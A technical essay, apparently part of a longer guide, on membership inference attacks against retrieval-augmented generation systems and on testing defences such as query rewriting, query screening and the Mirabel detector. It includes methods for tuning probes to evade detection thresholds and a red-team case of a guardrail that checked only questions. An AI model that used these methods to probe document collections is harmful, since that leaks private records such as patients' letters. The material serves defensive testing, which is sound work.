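Suppose the system correctly names Mr K.'s second drug 90% of the time with the letter and 60% without it, and the month of the switch 80% of the time with the letter and 10% without it. The weights are then 1.79 for the drug and 3.58 for the month, so the month should count exactly twice as much. *E-MIA* uses a rough version of this weighting, applied to question formats instead of individual questions.

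MEntA's score also departs slightly from the theorem, because an answer can be a hit, a refusal or neither. The best score for three outcomes gives each its own weight, and MEntA's weights of +1, 0 and −1 may not be the right ones. A tester with calibration data, or a real attacker with some known members and non-members, could estimate better weights.

The attacker can also use a sequential test, updating Λ after every answer and stopping once it is high or low enough to decide. For the error rates in the last row of the table, the standard approximation gives an average of about 9 questions for a member and 5 for a non-member, instead of a fixed 15 for both. The true averages are a little higher because Λ usually overshoots the stopping point. An attacker checking thousands of candidates, most of them non-members, would need nearly two-thirds fewer queries in total. Tests of a defence that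 limits total queries should therefore include an attacker who stops early.

### What a partial defence buys

Few defences make members and non-members look identical. Most narrow the gap, and the attacker can respond by asking more. The Kullback–Leibler divergence shows how much more. It measures the average evidence for membership that one answer provides when the document really is there:

D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

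The unit is the nat, which is what information comes in when the logarithms are natural ones. To reach a given level of confidence, the attacker needs a number of questions roughly proportional to 1/D. If p₀ stays at 0.3 while a defence lowers p₁, the figures are:

| p₁ | Information per answer (nats) | Queries needed, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (no defence) | 0.53 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.19 | 2.8 |
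| 0.5 | 0.087 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 0.023 | 24 |

In the third row, the defence cuts the true-positive rate from 94% to 15% if the attacker keeps asking 15 questions and requiring 10 supporting answers. But an attacker who asks 100 questions and requires 43 supporting answers gets the rate back to 93%, with the false-positive rate still at 0.4%. Testing only the 15-question budget would have made the defence look much more effective than it is.

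The defence also makes the system less useful, because lowering p₁ from 0.8 to 0.5 means that Mr K. gets correct answers about his own treatment only half the time. Naseh and colleagues see this as the basic difficulty in stopping their attack, since the attack relies on the system's ability to answer questions from its documents, which is also the system's purpose.

The same formula may explain why MEntA can manage with fewer queries. Suppose, using invented rates, that a yes-or-no question gets a correct answer 90% of the time for member documents and 50% for non-members, because the system can guess. The divergence is then 0.37 nats per answer. For an open question with rates of 80% and 10%, it is 1.36 nats, nearly four times as much, even though the system answers correctly less often when it has the document. Nguyen and colleagues also argue that more specific questions carry more information,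 but they infer this from the attack's success and do not measure the divergence.

### When the answers are not independent

Answers are often correlated even once membership is fixed, but the calculations so far assume they are independent. A near-duplicate in the collection, or a language model that can already answer questions on the subject, makes most of the answers about a non-member correct. Every query also opens with the same description, so a poor description can make them all fail.

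Statisticians who survey people in clusters, such as households, have a standard correction for this. If every pair of answers has correlation ρ, then n answers are worth only

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, 30 answers are worth 30/6.8, or about 4.4. Asking more hardly helps, because n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 5.

Correlation affects the false-positive rate most. If each document has its own rate of supporting answers, drawn from a beta distribution, the averages can stay at 0.8 for members and 0.3 for non-members while answers about the same document have a correlation of 0.2. Under the rule that requires 10 supporting answers out of 15, the true-positive rate then drops from 94% to 81%, and the false-positive rate rises from 0.4% to 10%. Even with unlimited questions, about 6% of non-members would still pass the two-thirds mark, because the system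 answers most questions about those documents correctly.

So a tester cannot calculate the false-positive rate from the binomial formula and has to measure it on real non-members. Correlation also limits how much an attacker gains from extra queries. If the answers together provide at most as much evidence as five independent ones, an attacker who needs six times as much evidence can't get it by sending six times as many queries. A defence that only narrows the gap may therefore work better in practice than the table above suggests, but how much better depends on ρ, which none of the four attack papers reports.

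### How much a paraphrase adds

Answers to paraphrases of one question are likely to be more strongly correlated than answers to questions about different facts, because a model that guesses adalimumab once will probably guess it again when the wording changes. The 30% average rate of supporting answers for non-members would then combine facts the model nearly always guesses with facts it almost never guesses.

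In the extreme case where all paraphrases of a question get the same answer, five paraphrases give the attacker no more information than one. The attacker finds 80% of members and wrongly flags 30% of non-members, however many paraphrases it tries. Asking five questions about five independent facts reduces the share of non-members wrongly flagged to 3.1%.

Short documents make this a practical problem. Mr K.'s letter contains perhaps six facts: the condition, the first drug, when it started, when and why it stopped, and what replaced it. Nobody can write 30 independent questions about six facts, so most would be paraphrases or near-paraphrases of one another.

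Direct measurements of the correlation between responses to paraphrases of one prompt are hard to find. Kaur treats it as positive and gives a formula for the effective sample size, but does not measure it. The closest measurement comes from *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025), in which seven open-weight models judged whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference, with each model judging each answer ten times. On the half of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between two judgments of the same answer was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

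Those models were given the same prompt each time and had no retriever, so the figures show that an attacker gains very little by repeating a query word for word. Paraphrasing should do somewhat better, since new words can change what the retriever returns or how the model interprets the question.

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions in six versions, the original and five paraphrases. Models gave the same answer to all six versions in 70% to 85% of cases and chose at least two different answers in the rest. High agreement does not necessarily mean the answers are strongly correlated, because easy questions could produce much of the agreement on their own. If six answers were independent and each had a 95% chance of being right, all six would be right 74% of the time.

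Within RAG attacks, the closest thing to a test is a small experiment in which Naseh and colleagues compared three ways of generating questions, using 250 member documents and 250 non-members. They measured diversity as the average distance between the questions' embeddings. The most diverse set (0.55) and the least diverse (0.475) had the same success rate, 89.4%, and the set in between reached 90.7%. With 500 documents, a gap of 1.3 points could easily be chance. Embedding distance is also a poor guide to whether two questions concern different facts, because paraphrases can be far apart and questions about neighbouring dates can be close together. Oddly, the least diverse set came from the method designed to prevent duplicates, in which the model saw its earlier questions and had to write new ones.

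The designers of these attacks evidently believe that asking about different facts is more useful than rewording questions about the same fact. Nguyen and colleagues spread their questions over the whole document. *E-MIA* also puts coverage first and repeats only a few important details, in new words or another format. Neither paper directly compares the two strategies.

A tester could fairly easily check whether paraphrases or questions about different facts work better against a particular system. For each of several hundred members and non-members, the tester would send one set of five paraphrases of the same question and another of five questions about different facts. They would then compute the correlation within each set, separately for members and non-members, and compare the two sets' AUC. Paraphrases may help where the retriever is erratic or the defence adds fresh noise to each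 answer, because repeated answers to the same question can average out that randomness. They don't help when the model would have guessed the fact anyway.

### How the budget changes the ranking

Published comparisons between attacks depend heavily on how many questions each attack gets. The table shows AUCs from two studies that used Phi-4 as the language model. Naseh and colleagues gave the Interrogation Attack its full 30 questions, while Nguyen and colleagues gave that attack and MEntA five each. The masked-word attack uses a single query.

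| Attack | Study | Queries per document | NFCorpus | SCIDOCS | TREC-COVID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrogation Attack | 30-question | 30 | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.968 |
| Masked words | 30-question | 1 | 0.793 | 0.837 | 0.761 |
| Interrogation Attack | 5-question | 5 | 0.756 | 0.915 | 0.816 |
| Masked words | 5-question | 1 | 0.874 | 0.891 | 0.781 |
| DCMI | 5-question | 2 | 0.828 | 0.941 | 0.886 |
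| MEntA | 5-question | 5 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.893 |

On NFCorpus, the Interrogation Attack is well behind the masked-word attack in the five-question study but far ahead of it in the other. Someone who read only one of the studies could therefore conclude that natural yes-or-no questions are either a weak attack on medical documents or close to unbeatable. With five questions, MEntA nearly matches the 30-question Interrogation Attack on NFCorpus and SCIDOCS but is clearly behind it on TREC-COVID.

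The number of questions doesn't fully explain the difference in results. The two studies used different retrievers, and the system in the 30-question study also reworded each query before retrieval, which if anything should have made the attack harder. The masked-word attack used one query in both studies but scored 0.793 in one and 0.874 in the other. Results differ even when the number of questions is the same. Naseh and colleagues report that with Llama 3.1, five questions were enough to beat every older attack they tested, which on NFCorpus means an AUC above 0.852. Nguyen and colleagues got 0.808 with the same collection, model and number of questions.

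The instructions given to the target system may also have favoured MEntA. In the five-question study, the system had to reply in one or two sentences and add a brief explanation, which provided plenty of claims to test for entailment. A product that answers in single words would provide far fewer, but this would not weaken the Interrogation Attack.

With those reservations, MEntA is the better attacker when it can ask only a few questions. With five questions, it had the highest AUC in 11 of the 12 combinations of collection and language model that Nguyen and colleagues tried. The exception was TREC-COVID with Llama 3.1, where the Interrogation Attack scored 0.847 and MEntA 0.801. When they varied the number of questions on NFCorpus, MEntA came close to its best within five to ten, while the Interrogation Attack improved more slowly and needed more questions to peak.

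A tester should therefore run both attacks on the same system at several budgets, for example 1, 5, 15 and 30 questions per document, and plot the results. If a curve is still rising at the largest budget, the defence has only increased the number of questions the attack needs, and the operator needs to know how many more an attacker could ask. If the curve has levelled off well below the undefended one, further answers are probably repeating what earlier ones revealed, and questions about different facts may raise the curve.

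## Testing defences that rewrite or screen the query

Query rewriting works best against attacks that rely on exact wording, such as the masked-word attack (MBA), which asks the system to fill in blanks in a passage from the target document. If the rewriter rephrases the passage, the blanks may no longer correspond to words in the document. Rewriting can also remove the fixed phrases that some attacks use to control the form of the answer.

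A question that relies on its meaning to retrieve a document will still work after the defence rewrites it. If someone asks whether Mr K. stopped methotrexate because of a liver test, any acceptable rewrite will still mention him, the drug and the test, so it will retrieve the same letter as the original.

### Retrieval and inference after rewriting

The earliest evidence in favour of rewriting comes from *Generating Is Believing*. Its attack, S2MIA, sends part of a document and checks whether the answer resembles the original. Without a defence, the attack's AUC was between 0.765 and 0.893, depending on the language model and dataset. Rewriting the query reduced it to between 0.511 and 0.606, and telling the model to summarise retrieved text instead of repeating it reduced it to between 0.491 and 0.598. Both ranges are close to chance. Re-ranking, which here means reordering the retrieved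 documents, reduced it to between 0.587 and 0.697. The paper calls that reduction marginal, but even the highest AUC with re-ranking is below the lowest one without a defence.

Naseh and colleagues tested rewriting against several attacks. They had GPT-4o rewrite each query like a copy-editor, keeping all the information and roughly the same length. These are their results for NFCorpus, with Llama 3.1 as the language model and GTE as the retriever:

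| Attack | Queries that retrieved the target | AUC | Members found at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrogation Attack | 98.6% → 96.9% | 0.972 → 0.966 | 49% → 51% |
| Masked words | 100% → 100% | 0.989 → 0.852 | 92% → 37% |
| S2MIA | 99.1% → 99.7% | 0.727 → 0.753 | 3% → 21% |

Rewriting the query barely affected the Interrogation Attack. It weakened the masked-word attack much more, although the target document still reached the prompt every time. The failure therefore came after retrieval, when the model had to fill in the blanks. On SCIDOCS, however, the masked-word attack still found 80% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, down from 99%.

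A simple calculation shows why a small drop in retrieval barely matters. If a share r of the attacker's queries retrieves the target, and the system answers correctly with probability a when it has the document and g when it does not, the overall rate of correct answers for members is

p₁ = r × a + (1 − r) × g

With the clinic's figures of a = 0.8 and g = 0.3, lowering r from 0.986 to 0.969 lowers p₁ from 0.793 to 0.785. To bring p₁ down to 0.5, the rewriter would have to make the retriever miss Mr K.'s letter 60% of the time, and the retriever would presumably miss it as often when Mr K. asked his own questions.

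Rewriters sometimes fail. Naseh and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-4o turned a question about dietary advice at the dentist into a description of someone asking that question. A mistake like this can cause the attacker to miss a member.

### Why one attack improved

Nguyen and colleagues tested rewriting, re-ranking and instructions separately, with Phi-4 as the language model. Their AUCs on NFCorpus were:

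| Attack | No defence | Rewriting | Re-ranking | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEntA | 0.989 | 0.977 | 0.975 | 0.984 |
| Interrogation Attack (5 questions) | 0.756 | 0.722 | 0.752 | 0.754 |
| DCMI | 0.828 | 0.843 | 0.832 | 0.773 |
| Masked words | 0.874 | 0.805 | 0.876 | 0.824 |
| S2MIA | 0.711 | 0.883 | 0.669 | 0.850 |

Rewriting the query had nearly defeated S2MIA in 2024, but now it unexpectedly made the attack much stronger. Rewriting also strengthened the attack on SCIDOCS (0.715 to 0.874) and TREC-COVID (0.604 to 0.731). Naseh and colleagues measured a smaller rise, which makes a fluke less likely.

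The experiments differ in several ways that could matter. In 2024 each "document" was a question with its answer, and the attacker sent only the question. *Generating Is Believing* attributes the defence's success to rewriting misleading the retriever, but gives no retrieval rates. This explanation is more plausible for a short question than for the half of a scientific abstract used in the later tests. The 2024 attacker also used the model's word probabilities to measure how predictable each answer was. Without them, one version of the attack fell from an AUC of 0.892 to 0.751 even before any defence was applied. The later tests used only the text of the answers, and newer language models.

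Rewriting might help the attacker by removing false alarms. The S2MIA query is half of the target document, so a model that echoes the query produces an answer resembling the document, even if the system doesn't hold it. After rewriting, an echo matches the original less closely, and the exact wording has to come from the retrieved document. That would fit the jump in members found from 3% to 21% at a 1% false-positive rate. It fits the rise under the instruction less well, because the instruction didn't change the query, although a model told not to repeat retrieved text might also echo the query less. Neither study tested this explanation. A tester could check whether non-members' scores fall when rewriting is on.

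Whatever the cause, an attacker can reword a query before sending it, so the 0.711 measured without a defence is probably lower than S2MIA could have achieved on that system. The attack needed more tuning before anyone used it to judge a defence.

### How freely the rewriter rewrites

Results also conflict for DCMI, which compares the system's responses to a text and to a copy with a few words changed. Gao and colleagues found that rewriting cut its AUC from 0.753 to 0.560 on medical dialogues. Nguyen and colleagues found that the AUC rose slightly on NFCorpus and fell by only 0.03 to 0.04 on the other two collections.

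The rewriters' instructions may explain much of this. Gao and colleagues rewrote queries in different styles while keeping their core meaning, which could easily obscure a difference of a few words. Nguyen and colleagues told their rewriter to leave technical terms, names, numbers and measurements as they were and to change only sentence structure and connecting words, which would preserve many of the words DCMI alters.

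The keywords that help MEntA find its target would also survive a gentle rewrite. Against a gentle rewriter, MEntA lost 0.012 of AUC on NFCorpus, 0.038 on SCIDOCS and 0.047 on TREC-COVID. A rewriter that changes more might drop the description at the front of each query, leaving a question that fits hundreds of letters. An operator could try this, but it could also remove details that ordinary users need. Without his name, Mr K.'s question could retrieve another patient's letter.

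### Re-ranking and instructions

In the 2026 tests, re-ranking meant shuffling the retrieved documents at random before the model read them. The target document stayed in the prompt, so shuffling was unlikely to give much protection. Across all five attacks and three collections, it changed AUC by between −0.060 and +0.022, which shows that the attacks don't depend much on document order. A re-ranker that removes documents from the shortlist could behave differently and would need its own test.

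The instruction defence was also narrow. The undefended system already instructed the model to answer only from the retrieved text and to say "I don't know" when that text was insufficient. The defence added an instruction to summarise the text instead of repeating it. This lowered DCMI's AUC by between 0.055 and 0.079 but changed the results for MEntA and the Interrogation Attack by at most 0.015. A summary of Mr K.'s letter still includes his switch to adalimumab, which is enough to answer a question about the letter's content.

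Gao and colleagues tried a broader instruction, which told the model to ignore requests that probe the database and to avoid quoting from it. DCMI's AUC fell only from 0.753 to 0.707. They had more success rewriting the retrieved documents. GPT-3.5 reduced each one to a list of relations, such as "Mr K. – switched to – adalimumab", before the model answered, and the AUC fell to 0.518. The rewriting removes much of the wording that DCMI alters. But a list complete enough to answer Mr K.'s questions would also answer an attacker's, so the result may not hold for the Interrogation Attack or MEntA.

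### Screening the query

Naseh and colleagues tested two screens: GPT-4o with written instructions and examples, and Lakera Guard, a commercial product for detecting attempts to manipulate a language model. They ran 500 queries from each attack through both, and the screens flagged these shares:

| Attack | GPT-4o | Lakera Guard |
|---|---|---|
| RAG-MIA | 100% | 16.0% |
| Masked words | 92.8% | 97.4% |
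| S2MIA | 62.6% | 7.0% |
| Interrogation Attack | 1.2% | 5.0% |

Lakera Guard also flagged 12.6% of genuine questions from a medical chatbot dataset, more than twice the share of Interrogation Attack queries it flagged. An operator who made it stricter to catch the attack would probably block many more genuine questions first.

GPT-4o had instructions to look for attempts to uncover hidden text, metadata or system behaviour. The instructions included a request to summarise a patient's record as one example of a natural query. The 1.2% detection rate therefore doesn't show that questions about a document's content are undetectable, because the screen wasn't designed to catch them.

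The 2026 results make this clearer. Nguyen and colleagues used the same instructions with a smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, and took their benign queries from the test collections themselves. These are the shares it flagged:

| Collection | Interrogation Attack | MEntA | Benign queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus | 7.3% | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| SCIDOCS | 44.0% | 26.3% | 15.1% |
| TREC-COVID | 11.8% | 5.8% | 7.6% |

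On SCIDOCS, the screen flagged a substantial share of both natural-question attacks, so natural wording doesn't always hide an attack. But on TREC-COVID, it flagged MEntA less often than it flagged ordinary users.

The collection alone can't explain the 44%. The earlier test drew a quarter of its queries from SCIDOCS, and GPT-4o flagged only six of 500 Interrogation Attack queries. Even if all six came from SCIDOCS, they would be under 5% of that collection's queries. The change of model or differences in the generated questions must have contributed. A screen's detection rate is therefore specific to the model it uses, and the operator should measure it again after every model update.

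A detection rate of 26% is also less useful than it sounds. If one query in 1,000 on a system like the SCIDOCS one came from MEntA, only about one flagged query in 575 would be an attack. If the system only refuses flagged queries, the attacker can reword them and try again. At a constant detection rate of 26.3%, an attacker would need about seven queries on average to get five answers. At 44%, the Interrogation Attack would need about 54 to get 30 answers. Blocking accounts after repeated flags would make attacks harder, but with a false-alarm rate of 15%, it would also block some ordinary users.

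An advantage of screening before retrieval is that the decision doesn't depend on what is in the collection. A refusal from the screen therefore reveals nothing about whether a document is in the collection, whereas an "I don't know" from the language model does. A test attacker should learn to tell the two apart and count only the model's answer as evidence that a document is absent. If the product uses the same words for both, the attacker's scores become noisier.

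Screening questions also leaves the answers unchecked. El Yadini (2026), in *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please*, describes a red-team exercise in which a support assistant refused direct questions about itself but still disclosed internal documents, because its guardrail checked only questions.

### An attacker who has only a paraphrase

In the tests so far, the attacker started with the document's exact text and the system did the rewording. *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* tests an attacker who has only a paraphrase, but on a different kind of system. The user supplies a text and a question about it, and the system retrieves a similar worked example to show the language model how to answer. The attacker wants to know whether a particular example is in the collection.

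One of its attacks asks the question with only the opening words of the text, then repeats it with progressively more. If the collection holds the example, the model may answer correctly before the attacker has supplied the relevant part, so the attack gives the most weight to early correct answers. The researchers made the paraphrases by having Llama 3 70B replace words with synonyms and switch sentences between active and passive.

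With the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma as the language model, having only a paraphrase lowered this attack's AUC from 0.873 to 0.787 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. On NewsQA, which uses news stories, the AUC fell only from 0.894 to 0.887. The drop was larger for shorter queries. When the attacker used only the first 5% of the text, the AUC on SQuAD fell from 0.854 to 0.571, presumably because a few reworded opening words give the retriever little to match.

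A second attack uses a model on the attacker's own computer to estimate how well the system predicts the text. Its AUC on SQuAD fell only from 0.900 to 0.880. It also remained effective with a larger, 7-billion-parameter Gemma, while the first attack's AUC fell to between 0.537 and 0.573 when that attack used the whole paraphrased text. However, the second attack needs the system to continue the attacker's text one word at a time. An operator can prevent this by accepting the text and the question in separate fields and requiring longer outputs.

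The same paper tests ensemble prompting, a defence in which the system retrieves several examples and puts them in separate prompts, so that only one prompt can contain the target. The system then collects the answers, picks out their most frequent words and asks the model for a final answer based on those words. With the smaller Gemma and an attacker who had the exact text, the first attack's AUC on SQuAD fell from 0.873 to between 0.524 and 0.570, depending on the number of prompts. On NewsQA it fell from 0.894 to 0.697 with two prompts and 0.546 with five. The results for Pythia, another language model, are less dependable because two of the datasets have identical figures in every column, which suggests a copying error.

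This is a large reduction, but it may not carry over to ordinary RAG. In the system tested, the user supplies the text that contains the answer and the retrieved example only shows the model what to do, whereas in the clinic the answer is in the retrieved letter. If five prompts each contain a different letter, only one mentions Mr K.'s adalimumab, and the vote could discard the fact he asked for. The paper gives no figures for answer quality under the defence, so a tester would have to measure that as well as the leak.

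### Finding the stage that fails

A tester should first tune the attack with the defence switched off, on documents set aside for this purpose. Tuning means trying several wordings of each query, including some produced by a rewriter. Otherwise the test could repeat the S2MIA result, in which a defence appeared to help an attack that performed badly without it.

The tester then fixes the queries, switches the defence on and records three things separately:

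- **Detection:** the share of attack queries and benign queries that the screen flags. During the test, the screen should log its decision but let the query through, because a blocked query provides no information about the later stages.
- **Retrieval:** the share of queries about member documents that bring the target into the prompt, before and after rewriting. The tester needs to save the rewritten queries too, so that someone can read the ones that failed.
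- **Inference:** the AUC and the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate, first with every query let through and then with flagged queries blocked.

These records show what an attacker would need to change. If the queries retrieve the document less often, the rewriter has probably removed words that identified it, and the attacker can try describing the document differently. If the queries still retrieve the document but inference fails, as with the masked-word attack, the attacker can ask for the missing detail in an ordinary question. If the screen catches most of the queries, the attacker can change whatever those queries have in common. The tester should make these changes and run the attack again with the defence on.

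Defences that will operate together also need to be tested together. Nguyen and colleagues applied their defences one at a time, so their results don't show how a rewriter and a screen interact. The order could matter, because a screen that runs after the rewriter instead of before it may miss a suspicious phrase that the rewriter has removed from the attacker's query.

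## Testing defences that hide a closely matched document

Rewriting a query rarely keeps the target document out of the prompt, so the next place to intervene is after the retriever scores the collection and before the model reads anything. Mirabel, a detector by Choi and colleagues, does this by hiding an unusually close match from the model. It uses only the similarity scores, not the wording of the query. A probe written about one document usually matches that document far better than any other, so one score stands out if the collection holds the document.

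### How Mirabel sets its threshold

For each query, the system computes the similarity score of all n documents, sets the highest score aside, and takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the others. It then needs to know how high the best of n ordinary scores could get by chance. Some document always comes top, and the top score tends to be higher in a larger collection. If the scores are independent and follow a normal distribution, their maximum approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, a standard statistical model of extremes. That gives the threshold

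τ = μ + σ√(2 ln n) + cσ/√(2 ln n), where c = −ln(−ln(1 − ρ))

Here ρ is the significance level, the share of ordinary queries that the rule is expected to flag by mistake. Choi and colleagues use ρ = 0.05, which makes c about 2.97.

For example, a collection of 3,600 documents, about the size of NFCorpus, might have a mean score of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The square root of 2 ln 3,600 is 4.05, so the typical maximum is 0.40 + 0.05 × 4.05, or 0.602. The last term adds 2.97 × 0.05 / 4.05, or 0.037, which brings the threshold to about 0.64. If the clinic's scores had this mean and spread, Mr K.'s letter, at 0.84, would be far above the threshold.

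When the top score exceeds the threshold, the model reads the documents ranked 2 to k + 1 instead of 1 to k. These are the documents the retriever would have returned if the letter were not in the collection. Refusing to answer when there is a close match would protect the letter less well, because the attacker could infer from the refusal that a close match exists.

The formula is approximate. For 3,600 independent normal scores, the true 5% cut-off is about 0.61, and only about 0.3% of ordinary queries would exceed 0.64. Real false-alarm rates are far higher than either 0.3% or 5%, because a good retriever gives a relevant document an unusually high score whoever is asking.

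### The original results

Choi and colleagues tested Mirabel with a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, and an embedding model called BGE-M3. They measured each attack's advantage, meaning how far its accuracy was from the 50% expected from guessing. These are the figures without and with Mirabel:

| Attack | NFCorpus | SCIDOCS | TREC-COVID | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrogation Attack | 0.403 → 0.008 | 0.380 → 0.010 | 0.254 → 0.083 | 0.346 → 0.034 |
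| Masked words | 0.377 → 0.019 | 0.406 → 0.101 | 0.313 → 0.139 | 0.365 → 0.086 |
| S2MIA | 0.188 → 0.024 | 0.126 → 0.006 | 0.119 → 0.021 | 0.144 → 0.017 |

An average advantage of 0.346 means that the Interrogation Attack was right about 85% of the time. With Mirabel, it was right about 53% of the time.

Accuracy at one cut-off can understate the attacker's remaining advantage, since an attacker could choose a better cut-off. The paper therefore also reports the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two groups' score distributions at any cut-off. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the best available advantage is half that gap. For the Interrogation Attack with Mirabel on, this advantage averages 0.059, which is higher than the 0.034 at the single cut-off but still much lower than on the undefended system.

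The defence weakened the masked-word attack less. On SCIDOCS the attack found only 28% of members, but 79% of the documents it labelled as members were members. Choi and colleagues don't report true-positive rates at a low false-positive rate, so their results don't show how many members an attacker could still identify with confidence.

Hiding documents reduced accuracy only slightly in their tests on ordinary questions. They used 200 questions from each of two general-knowledge sets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, with a sample of Wikipedia as the collection. With five retrieved passages, the share of answers containing the correct text fell from 27.2% to 25.3% on Natural Questions and from 73.0% to 70.0% on TriviaQA. The largest loss in any setting was four percentage points.

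Wikipedia is an easy test for this defence because several passages may contain the same fact. The clinic, however, has only one letter about Mr K.'s change of drug. When he asks what he took after methotrexate, Mirabel hides that letter, and the best remaining match is another patient's methotrexate letter. The system might answer "I don't know", or it might name the other patient's drug.

The protection also depends on the embedding model. When Choi and colleagues replaced BGE-M3 with GTE, Mirabel still worked well on NFCorpus and SCIDOCS. On TREC-COVID it barely reduced the attacks' advantage, which went from 0.222 to 0.205 for the Interrogation Attack and from 0.297 to 0.290 for the masked-word attack. They suggest that an embedding model may give high scores to any two texts that share a word such as "COVID", which makes the target harder to pick out. An operator who changes the embedding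 model therefore has to test the defence again.

### The 2026 re-test

Nguyen and colleagues ran Mirabel at the recommended significance level on 1,000 queries from each attack and 1,000 benign queries per collection. It flagged these shares:

| Collection | MEntA | Interrogation Attack | Masked words | Benign queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus | 73.8% | 72.5% | 44.8% | 59.6% |
| SCIDOCS | 99.1% | 99.3% | 59.3% | 88.1% |
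| TREC-COVID | 45.4% | 40.0% | 46.6% | 51.8% |

Mirabel's 99.1% detection rate on SCIDOCS is much less useful when attacks are rare. Suppose one query in 1,000 is a MEntA probe. Out of a million queries, Mirabel would flag 991 of the 1,000 probes and about 880,000 of the 999,000 benign queries. Only about 0.11% of its alarms would be correct. Since 0.10% of all queries are probes, an operator would learn almost nothing from an alarm. On TREC-COVID, a flagged query would be slightly less likely than average to be a probe, because Mirabel flagged ordinary users' queries more often than MEntA's. For half the alarms on SCIDOCS to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%.

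On SCIDOCS, Mirabel as designed would remove the best-matching document from the results of nearly nine in ten ordinary queries, but it would not block any of them. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as blocking or slowing down nearly 90% of legitimate queries, which would be true if an operator used the alarm to refuse service. Neither paper measured how removing the document affects the answers on any of the three collections.

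Benign queries written for a collection set off the alarm because they are often about something only one or a few documents cover. One benign SCIDOCS query in the re-test is about whether Deep Voice, a speech-synthesis system, supports a particular kind of neural network. If the collection holds one paper on Deep Voice, that paper's score will stand out, as it would for an attacker's query. Nguyen and colleagues add that people who refine a question or follow it up produce the same pattern.

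They also suggest that Mirabel looked better in the original paper because its false-alarm rates came from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, but this can't be the whole explanation. The original detection tests used queries from the same three collections as the re-test, and their precision figures imply that Mirabel flagged about 25% of benign queries on NFCorpus and 26% on SCIDOCS. On TREC-COVID it flagged none of 50. The original rates on NFCorpus and SCIDOCS were therefore already about five times the nominal 5%, and the re-test found rates two to three times higher again.

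Different embedding models may account for much of the remaining gap. The re-test's default was all-mpnet-base-v2 instead of BGE-M3, and the threshold depends entirely on the distribution of the model's scores. Sampling matters too, at least for TREC-COVID, which has only 50 queries, so a sample of 1,000 must contain repeats or queries from elsewhere.

The papers may also count successes differently. Mirabel can only protect a document that is in the collection, so Choi and colleagues count an alarm as correct only if the attacker is asking about such a document, and as an error otherwise. Nguyen and colleagues report the share of all attack queries flagged and don't say whether those queries are only about documents in the collection. If half of them were about absent documents, a perfect Mirabel would flag 50%. That could explain why its detection of masked-word queries fell from at least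 99% on every collection to between 45% and 59%, though a change of embedding model could also have caused the drop.

### Getting under the threshold

An adaptive attacker needs a probe that matches the target well enough to retrieve it without triggering the alarm. With k = 3, the target only has to outscore the third-best of the other documents. In the worked example that document scores about 0.56, so any probe that gives the target a score between 0.56 and 0.64 puts it in the prompt unflagged. With k = 20, the lower limit drops to about 0.53, so an operator who raises k to give users fuller answers also widens the range of scores the attacker can use. Raising the significance level to 0.2 lowers the threshold only to 0.62 and causes more false alarms.

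An attacker who has the document and knows the embedding model can aim for this range. They can score each candidate question against the document on their own computer, then make the description at the front of the query vaguer until the score falls far enough. However, a vaguer description fits more documents. A question about "a patient who changed psoriasis drugs" might score 0.60 against Mr K.'s letter, but if three other letters score 0.61, his never reaches the model.

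Choi and colleagues reply that weakly matched probes are likely to fail anyway, because a low score means that the question was too general or had little to do with the target. They use this argument to explain why the Interrogation Attack's advantage on TREC-COVID fell from 0.254 to 0.083 even though Mirabel missed about 30% of the queries about members.

This is plausible for questions that score low by accident, but much less convincing for questions that an attacker has selected because they score moderately and still depend on the document. The paper's own results with GTE also count against it. On TREC-COVID, the Interrogation Attack kept 92% of its advantage with Mirabel on, so the probes that escaped must have worked well enough to separate members from non-members, even though nobody had tuned them to escape.

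*E-MIA* offers indirect evidence that a short description can be enough. Its exam questions contain a few names or keywords from the document instead of whole passages, and the retriever returned the target document for every question in the paper's rewriting tests. The paper gives no similarity scores and doesn't test Mirabel, so its questions may still score well above the threshold.

Even without tuning, the missed probes in the re-test could be enough for an attacker who asks more questions. Suppose the system answers 80% of questions correctly when it can use the letter and 30% when Mirabel hides it or the clinic doesn't have it. If Mirabel flags each question independently at the rates measured for MEntA, the same calculation as for other partial defences gives:

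| Share of probes flagged | Correct answers about members | Queries needed, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|
| 45.4% (TREC-COVID) | 57% | 3.3 |
| 73.8% (NFCorpus) | 43% | 14 |
| 99.1% (SCIDOCS) | 30.5% | more than 10,000 |

A detector that catches nearly every probe would therefore be a very strong defence, while one that catches half would only slow the attacker down. But Mirabel's decisions about one document are unlikely to be independent, because every question about it starts with the same description. At the extreme, Mirabel could reach its average detection rate of 73.8% by hiding about three-quarters of the targets from every question and never hiding the rest. The attacker would then find the unprotected members with the usual number of questions. Partial protection of every document could produce the same average, so a tester should report the rate for each document.

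### What hiding one document leaves behind

In the original tests on TREC-COVID, Mirabel flagged 99% of masked-word queries about members, yet the masked-word attack kept an advantage of 0.139. The Interrogation Attack kept a smaller advantage, 0.083, even though Mirabel flagged only 70.5% of its queries. If the system had hidden 99% of the targets and nothing else in the collection could replace them, the masked-word attack should have been almost unable to tell members from non-members. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but part of the reason may be that the detection test used far fewer queries than the attack test.

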